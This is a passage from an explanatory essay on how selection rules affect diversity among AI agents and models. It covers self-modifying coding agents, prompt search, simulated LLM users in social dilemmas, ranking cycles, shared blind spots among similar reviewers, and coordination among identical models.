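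1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Lo and Zhao mention the system as an example of AI search that resembles evolution. But no agent ever leaves the archive, however low its score. The score only affects how often an agent becomes a parent, through the weight

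$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. If neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. So the designers have built in an advantage for neglected parents. It is weaker than the advantage of the rarer move in Hawk-Dove, because each child starts with $n=0$ and a successful family can keep growing through its younger members.

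After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. These scores are low by today's standards because the agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, but the comparison between rules for choosing parent agents is still useful.

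| Parent of the next agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row hardly selects at all, because a new agent replaces its parent even if it scores worse, provided it can still edit code. The version that always builds on the best agent is the one that selects strictly on a single score, and it did worse than the archive on both benchmarks. The gap on Polyglot is only four tasks out of 50, but chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain all of it, because three runs with the archive averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

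Part of the archive's advantage seems to come from keeping agents that scored lower than their parents. Two such agents, from iterations 4 and 56, were ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, and always building on the best agent would have excluded both.

Zhang and colleagues compared final performance and did not measure how much the agents' behaviour varied, so their result is about search getting stuck. The archive also cannot undergo complete variance collapse, because the original agent always remains in it. With the best-agent rule, all new agents descend from one parent until a better one appears, much as in the earlier example where nine developers copied a winner's weights. That could reduce variety in habits the benchmark does not measure, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

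### Whether a high score predicts good descendants

Choosing parents by score makes sense only if higher-scoring agents have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this in the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA (an earlier system that relies on benchmark performance) and their own system. For each agent, they correlated the highest score among its descendants with the measure its system uses to guide the search.

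| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family. It adds up all the tests that the agent and its descendants have passed and divides by the number they have attempted. An agent with a modest score can therefore remain a promising parent if its children do well. (When calculating the correlation, the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant, so that the measure could not predict a result from itself.)

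The correlations in the table give more weight to agents with more test results. Without those weights, the family measure leads only slightly on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its unweighted correlation on Polyglot is higher, at 0.87. Each system grew its own family tree, so each system's figures come from a different tree.

The correlation is weak partly because of how it is calculated. A child's descendants are also its parent's descendants, so the best score among an agent's descendants can only fall or stay the same from parent to child, while the agents' own scores tend to rise. Early agents therefore have low scores but high-scoring descendants, which lowers the correlation even if high-scoring agents are good parents.

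Taken at face value, correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 mean that these performance measures account for 7% to 20% of the variance in how good an agent's best descendant will be. By the rule for behaviours correlated with a score, selection that made the measure equal for all agents would leave at least 80% of that variance, unless the surviving agents were all copies of one winner.

After 800 task evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, and SICA's solved 30. Those margins are small, and repeated errors stopped SICA before it had used half its budget. The difference in processor time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. Wang and colleagues did not measure variety either. Their rule could conceivably reduce it, since one successful family may receive most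 of the new work.

### Keeping the best on each task

Selecting by many scores at once is another way to avoid getting stuck. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves an AI system's prompts without changing the model's weights. It runs a prompt on a few training tasks, then a language model reads the record of the run and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on every task in a separate selection set.

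To choose the next parent, GEPA finds the prompts that have the best score on at least one task. It removes any that another prompt equals or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It then picks among the rest, with chances proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best. Suppose there are three prompts and four tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
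| A | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 75% |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 25% |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% |

A rule that always builds on the candidate with the best average would choose A. Truncation selection that kept the top two would choose A and C, although A can do everything C can. GEPA drops C and keeps B, which has the lowest average but solves a task that A and C cannot. It chooses A as the parent three times out of four and B the rest of the time. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes the benefit as preserving access to task specialists.

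Agrawal and colleagues compared these rules on four sets of tasks, using the small model Qwen3 8B. With the original prompts, the average score was 48.8. Always building on the prompt with the best average score added 6.1 points, keeping the top four prompts added 5.1, and GEPA's rule added 12.4. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the best-average rule produced a prompt that scored 30.4, lower than the starting prompt's 36.9. In one run shown in the paper, the search under this rule found an improvement early and used the rest of its budget trying unsuccessfully to refine it.

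These are again final scores, so they are evidence about whether the search gets stuck. GEPA's rule does not guarantee variety, because if one prompt were best on every task, it would be the only parent. The other prompts stay in the pool, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out, but they have no further descendants unless they become best on some task. At the end, GEPA returns only the prompt with the highest average score.

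The idea is older than language models. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 for evolving computer programs, puts the tests in a new random order each time it needs a parent. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first test, then the best of those on the second, and so on. In the example, it would choose A three times out of four and B the rest, as GEPA does. Quality-diversity search protects differences more directly. MAP-Elites, a 2015 method by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each, even if it is not the best on any test. It can therefore preserve variety in a behaviour that the score does not measure, if the designers use that behaviour to define the cells. Agrawal and colleagues cite Mouret and Clune's work for their own approach, and Clune also helped to design the Darwin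 Gödel Machine.

### When researchers measure variety

Several experiments from 2026 track variety as well as performance. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the variance-collapse model directly. The population consists of settings for compressing a small language model, each specifying how many bits to use for each component. Variety is the number of components on which two settings differ, averaged over all pairs. If each component had only two options, coded as 0 and 1, this number would be exactly twice the sum of the components' variances.

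All versions of the search started with the same average variety and the same error in predicting text. The results after 30 generations, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Rule | Average number of differences | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 70.8 | 3.774 |
| Random sampling | 69.9 | 3.774 |
| Alternis, an alternative selection rule | 30.2 | 3.768 |
| Tournament selection | 14.8 | 3.739 |

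Tournament selection draws a few candidates and makes the best of them a parent. It removed 79% of the variety in 30 generations but also found the best settings, so the narrowing was not a sign of a stuck search over that period. The paper warns that early convergence could do harm with a different mutation rate or starting population. Some of the loss may also come from copying, since a finite population loses variants by chance. This measure of variety compares settings, so it does not show whether the compressed models behave more alike.

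A population can be varied by one measure and nearly uniform by another. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) examines searches in which language models propose molecules, programs and other designs. In the search for molecules, the proposals kept a moderate chemical diversity of 0.46 to 0.59, but 66% to 94% of them relied on one underlying principle. In the search for fast computing routines, 96% to 99% of proposals used the leading approach, although the text of the code still varied considerably for three of the four models. Principles whose first attempts scored well tended to receive more of the later effort. Selection on early scores would produce this pattern, but the paper reports an association, not a measured effect of selection. On a further problem, called Dolphin, none of 25 runs met the paper's criteria for even limited evidence of narrowing.

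The model that writes the variations can also reduce variety without any selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to change a small program, then to change the result, repeating this for 300 steps. The programs steer an agent around a grid, but nobody scored them, and every valid change was kept. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already occurred. Most of the remaining variation was swaps within the same structure, such as "left" for "right". A traditional method that replaces random parts of the program did not converge in a comparable way.

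Mutation in the earlier equations keeps adding variance, whereas a language model's changes may reduce it by pulling programs toward a few familiar forms. However, the result describes repetition within a chain. Different chains could settle on different structures, which would preserve variety between them.

Separate populations help preserve variety only while they stay separate. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods that evolve two pools of programs for packing circles. When programs often moved between the pools, the pools formed a single cluster on a map of text similarity. A method that kept the pools apart produced two distinct clusters, but one contained only low-scoring programs. Isolation therefore maintained the difference partly by retaining low-scoring programs, which a market would be less likely to keep paying for.

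### Five hundred and twelve users who copy success

Unlike in the systems above, a candidate's score in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) depends on what the rest of the population does as well as on its own performance. The study simulated 512 users whose AI assistants play games on their behalf. There are six types of user, each combining one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with one of two attitudes (Collective or Selfish). For each type and each game, the model wrote 512 strategies in advance and turned them into code.

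All three games pit individual gain against the common good. In the Public Goods Game, each player can keep one point or contribute it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. A contributor in a group of $n$ gets back only $2/n$ of a point from its own contribution, so it loses half a point by contributing in a group of four and almost a whole point in a group of 64. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everyone gains if at least half the group contributes, but players who don't contribute keep an extra point. In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a shared stock that can run out.

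In each generation, every user plays at least four games of 20 rounds, in groups of either four or 64. Each user then looks at one random peer and copies that peer's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{peer}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

where the payoffs $\pi$ run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. The main experiments use $\beta=1$, which is gentle. A user copies a peer who earned 0.1 more with a probability of 52.5%, and a peer who earned 0.1 less with a probability of 47.5%. If one of two types always earned 0.1 more than the other, its share $q$ would grow by about $0.05\,q(1-q)$ per generation, which is the replicator equation with a selection strength of 0.05.

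Each generation, every user's model has a 0.25% chance of mutating, and so does their attitude, which adds up to between two and three changes across the population. Willis and colleagues ran each combination of game and group size 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

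| Game | Group size | Most common type | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 4 | Gemini, Selfish (27%) | 40% | 65% |
| Collective Risk | 4 | GPT, Selfish (38%) | 18% | 57% |
| Common Pool | 4 | Gemini, Collective (43%) | 56% | 91% |
| Public Goods | 64 | GPT, Selfish (65%) | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 64 | GPT, Selfish (80%) | 9% | 23% |
| Common Pool | 64 | Claude, Selfish (38%) | 19% | 15% |

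Selfish users dominated the large groups, and welfare was poor in all three games. But the population kept fluctuating around an attractor, a mix of types toward which selection and mutation tend to return it, rather than settling permanently on one type.

This looks like a balance between mutation and selection. If one attitude has a lower payoff, mutation should hold its share at roughly the mutation rate divided by the strength of selection, or $0.0025/0.05 = 5\%$ for a payoff gap of 0.1. Quadrupling the selection strength should cut that share to about a quarter. When the researchers raised $\beta$ from 1 to 4 in groups of 64, the Collective share fell to about a third of its previous level, from 11% to 4%, from 9% to 3% and from 19% to 6%. This is close to the simple prediction, even though real payoff gaps change with the mix of users.

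The published shares put a ceiling on how much variety was left. Squaring the six average shares, adding them up and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance that two randomly chosen users have different types. Six equally common types would give 0.83. For groups of 64, the figures are:

| Game | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Collective Risk | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
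| Common Pool | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

These are ceilings because the shares are averages over 100 runs. GPT's Selfish type could average 65% by holding about 65% of users in every run, or by holding nearly all users in some runs and few in others. In the second case, most users within a run would have the same type, and the true figure would be much lower. The ceilings still fall in all three games as selection gets stronger, which is consistent with a variance collapse that mutation keeps incomplete.

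Even users of the same type did not all behave alike. A user who copies a peer gets the peer's model and attitude but draws a new strategy from the 512 available for that type. When Willis and colleagues tested the strategies in groups of four, the average distance between GPT's Selfish strategies for the Public Goods Game was 0.8 times that between random patterns of play. Members of a population entirely of this type would therefore still vary considerably in how they respond to others, although nearly all would seldom contribute.

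### From experiments to the market

Some of these rules have counterparts among commercial models. Open-weight models that remain available for download resemble the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. Buyers who choose a different model for each job act somewhat like GEPA. A buyer who looked only at the overall score on October's Intelligence Index would choose Claude Opus 5.5, but GEPA's rule would also keep the five models that beat it on individual benchmarks.

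In the searches over coding agents and prompts, the underlying model stays fixed, so all candidates share its knowledge and most of its habits, whereas a commercial developer can retrain the model. Willis and colleagues let users switch models, but no developer in their simulation responds to losing users. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would slow selection in a real market.

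An experimenter also sets the selection rule for every system in the experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine can require its search to return to neglected agents, but no single company can make its rivals keep selling an unprofitable model or make buyers try it. Variety in the market therefore lasts only if someone finds it worth paying for or if copies cost little to keep.

Unlike the market, the experiments have a complete record of which agent each new agent was built from. Zhang and colleagues say they will release the code changes and logs of all their agents. With similar records from the version that always builds on the best agent, researchers could compare habits that the benchmark didn't score, such as how often an agent rereads a file before editing it, and see whether that stricter rule had made those habits less varied too.

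## What a narrowed population does to rankings and shared failures

A population that has lost its variety is easier to rank. Competitors don't always have a clear order from best to worst. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one rival and loses to the other, so no rating can put the three in order. Cebra and Strang, whose variance equations came up earlier, argue that many competitive systems do have a clear order because selection tends to narrow populations, and similar competitors rarely form such cycles.

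### Why similar competitors form a ranking

Suppose each competitor has two traits, and let $u$ and $v$ be the traits of two competitors, measured as distances from the population's average. If small changes in traits make only small changes in results, the first competitor's advantage over the second is approximately

$$f(u,v) \approx r(u) - r(v) + c\,(u_1v_2 - u_2v_1).$$

Here $r$ is a rating, and $c$ sets the strength of the last term. Only the last term can produce a cycle, since it depends on how the two competitors' traits combine. The ratings alone can't, because if A's rating is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's.

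Where selection still pushes in one direction, as at a boundary, rating differences are proportional to trait differences. The last term multiplies two distances, so it shrinks faster. Say that ratings put A 2 points ahead of B and B 2 points ahead of C, while the last term gives 6 points to A against B, to B against C and to C against A. Halving all the trait differences halves the 2s and quarters the 6s:

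| Trait differences | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 8 | −2 | 82% |
| Half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 53% |
| Quarter | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 22% |
| Eighth | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 7% |

The cyclic share is the fraction of the sum of squared leads that comes from the last term. C beats A at first, but one halving removes the cycle. Cebra and Strang prove that as such a population keeps narrowing, the probability that its contests contain no cycles approaches 1.

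At an interior balance point, selection favours no direction, so rating differences come only from the curvature of the payoffs. They then depend on products of distances, as the cyclic term does, and shrink at the same rate. Cycles can therefore survive however narrow the population becomes, provided competitors differ in at least two traits. With only one trait, the cyclic term is zero, because it must change sign when two competitors are swapped, but the product of their distances is the same in either order. Any cycles then come from smaller corrections.

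The table shows how halving the spread of an already narrow population changes the squared size of the cyclic part relative to the ranked part.

| Where the population gathers | One trait | Several traits |
|---|---|---|
| At a boundary, or elsewhere if selection still has a direction | Falls to a sixteenth | Falls to a quarter |
| At an interior balance point | Falls to a quarter | Stays the same |

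Cebra and Strang simulated three games in which a competitor's only trait was its probability of choosing one of two moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population reached the boundary in under ten generations, and the cyclic part fell to nearly zero. In the Stag Hunt, the cyclic part settled at about 1%. In Chicken, a relative of Hawk-Dove in which the players crash if neither gives way, it rose and then fell to about 10%, but it stayed at around 40% when the random changes between parent and child were ten times larger. They also tried random games with four traits, and in one set the cyclic part fell from 100% to 6%.

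The theorem does not cover diverse populations, or games in which a tiny change in a trait can transform the result. Not every population narrows, either. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) discusses two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the equilibrium of such a game uses every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, the population cycles under the replicator equation and never settles.

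### What a single rating can hide

Ratings from head-to-head contests are often based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one number and assumes that the difference between two competitors' numbers determines each one's chance of winning. A cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, suggests that one number per competitor is not enough.

This suggests an inference that goes beyond the theorem. If AI models narrow toward a boundary, cycles among them should fade, and a single rating should fit their results better. The improved fit would come from the models' similarity, even if the rating still missed something important, so evaluators would lose the warning without having solved the problem. (A test with a fixed answer key never gives this warning, because total scores always have an order.)

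Go shows how a ranking can mislead in this way. People long thought the game had hardly any cycles. Cebra and Strang recount that researchers then found programs that beat superhuman programs but lose to amateur humans. Contests among the usual strong players would not have revealed that cycle.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that learned a card game by playing one another. Among the 20 best, an agent's rank within the group did little to predict its rank against two language models from outside it (correlation −0.12). This is weak evidence, because 20 agents are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and all of them beat the language models in more than 80% of games.

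Crowding can also distort a rating directly. In a tournament with one player who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and eight who always play scissors, rock wins eight of its nine matches and paper wins one, although they would be equal with one player of each kind. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings, which closely resemble Bradley–Terry ratings, are vulnerable to redundant entries like these. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rating that stays the same when someone adds copies of an existing competitor. Under an ordinary rating, a crowd of similar models raises the score of any model that beats them. That could help a rare type to spread, much as rarity helps in Hawk-Dove.

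### Cycles among language models

The clearest evidence of cycles comes from human votes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an older set of Chatbot Arena votes, keeping 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single rating was correct and only chance produced cycles. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large ($p=0.008$), but it is small in practical terms. The excess seemed largest for coding prompts, which may take more attention to judge.

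Because the votes come from many people and prompts, pooling them can create cycles even when every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for apparent cycles in language models' own preferences. Such a cycle is still a reason to doubt a single rating, because it means different users would be better off with different models.

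Xing also shows that a single rating can give the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests against each of B and C, and B wins 88% of its contests against C. With 100 contests per pair, A wins 120 in total and B wins 128, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first even though A beats both rivals.

With an AI judge, the amount of cycling depends on whether results are averaged over prompts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the replies of 20 models from 2024 or earlier. They found no outright cycles after averaging over all prompts, but on individual prompts, cycles appeared 4.0% of the time for three models of clearly different strength and 8.5% for three of similar strength.

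That increase is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the theorem is about similar traits, and two equally strong models can behave quite differently. Their rating difference is then close to zero, so the cyclic term can more easily decide which one wins. Some of the cycles also come from the judge. When the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, cycles appeared on more than 20% of prompts regardless of the models' relative strength, and its verdicts depended heavily on which reply came first.

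Games need no judge, but their results can be noisy. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 8 loops of wins and losses among 20 models playing chess, and 79 to 93 in each of four other games. Each pair met only once per tournament, so chance could easily account for the loops. If every match were a coin toss with no draws, a quarter of the 1,140 possible trios, or 285, would form a loop on average.

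*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports far more data, with 20,000 poker hands for each pair among ten models. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin in chips, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, and lost to the other seven models. If either Gemini model beat any of those seven, the results contain a cycle. The order also changed between games. Gemini 3 Pro was first in chess and eighth in poker, while GPT-5.2 was first in poker and fourth in chess. Evaluators still use overall ratings, which hide such differences. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fits one Bradley–Terry rating to results from ten games, though it also reports results for each game and a profile of each model's skills.

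So language models show some cycles, but the cycles are weak once evaluators average over many prompts. This only weakly supports the inference about narrowed populations, because large differences in general capability would also produce a nearly perfect ranking, even among models that behave very differently. None of these studies compared cycles with the variety of the models' behaviour. To test the inference, researchers could pick groups of models with equal gaps in strength but different amounts of variety, and check whether the more varied groups have a larger cyclic share after allowing for noise.

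### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Similarity also matters when many agents do the same job. Suppose five reviewers check a document, and each misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the probability that all five miss a given error is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If the reviewers are identical, that probability is 1 in 10, because the other four miss every error the first one misses.

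Even a small overlap in what the reviewers miss removes most of the benefit of using five. Suppose all five miss the same 1% of errors, and each also misses others independently, for a total of 10%. About one error in 100 then gets past all five, a thousand times as many as if their misses were fully independent. Using models from different developers should help, but it probably falls well short of independence, because such models share more mistakes than their accuracy explains.

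Every reviewer has a 10% miss rate in all three cases, so the variance in miss rates is zero. The danger is that the reviewers miss the same errors, and someone has to check for this because neither their scores nor that variance can reveal it. The Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* makes the related point that when several agents share a foundation model, their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

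*The Clone Game* (2026) extends this to agents that interact. It proves that a single attack can work against every member of a population even when the population achieves the best possible total payoff and no agent can gain by acting differently. For example, agents might score only by matching one another, with ten equally good moves to choose from. If they all settle on the same move, no agent can do better, but an attacker who finds a weakness in that move can exploit them all.

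The paper measures this danger as strategic collision, the expected rate at which an exploit of one agent's action transfers to others. Its remedy is a learning rule that gives agents a private niche and a bonus for rare behaviour. In six simple games, the average success of attacks was 0.472 under this rule, compared with 0.613 under a standard learning rule called Hedge, and the new rule kept 94% of Hedge's total payoff. However, almost half of the attacks still succeeded, and the result assumes that attacks target particular actions. In a market, someone would also have to fund the bonus, because an individual agent may gain nothing from making the population safer.

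### When being alike helps

Similar agents have an advantage when they need to make the same choice without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others for giving a different one.

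| Reward for | Two copies of one model agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | 72% | 31% |
| A different answer | 27% | 4% |

The models adjusted to the reward, but they were much better at matching than at differing. Asking them to list many answers and then pick one at random helped them differ. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested more than 20 models, likewise found that they often coordinate at least as well as people, except on questions that depend on subtle cultural context.

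Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in single-round games, telling each that the other players were running the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 as the standard prediction for players who cannot coordinate. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of two-player game. But several open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different moves. In team games with three possible moves, most of the models tested scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost.

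Identical learners can also fail to take different roles when they need to. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that if such learners start out the same, they converge on the same mixture of moves. In the Hawk-Dove game from earlier, two of them would each fight a third of the time and earn an average of two thirds of a point. If one always fought and the other always backed down, they would average a full point, although the fighter would get two points and the other none.

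Firms can hire better when their AI screeners use different information. In an example by Ballestero and colleagues, half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms can together hire half of the applicants. Each firm's screener can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If both screeners study the same source, they misjudge the same people, and 69% of those hired are highly productive. If they study different sources, 73% are. Firms could also try using different models to get more varied judgements, but this can make coordination harder in tasks that require agreement. In the naming experiment, pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of one model, whether they were rewarded for agreeing or for differing.
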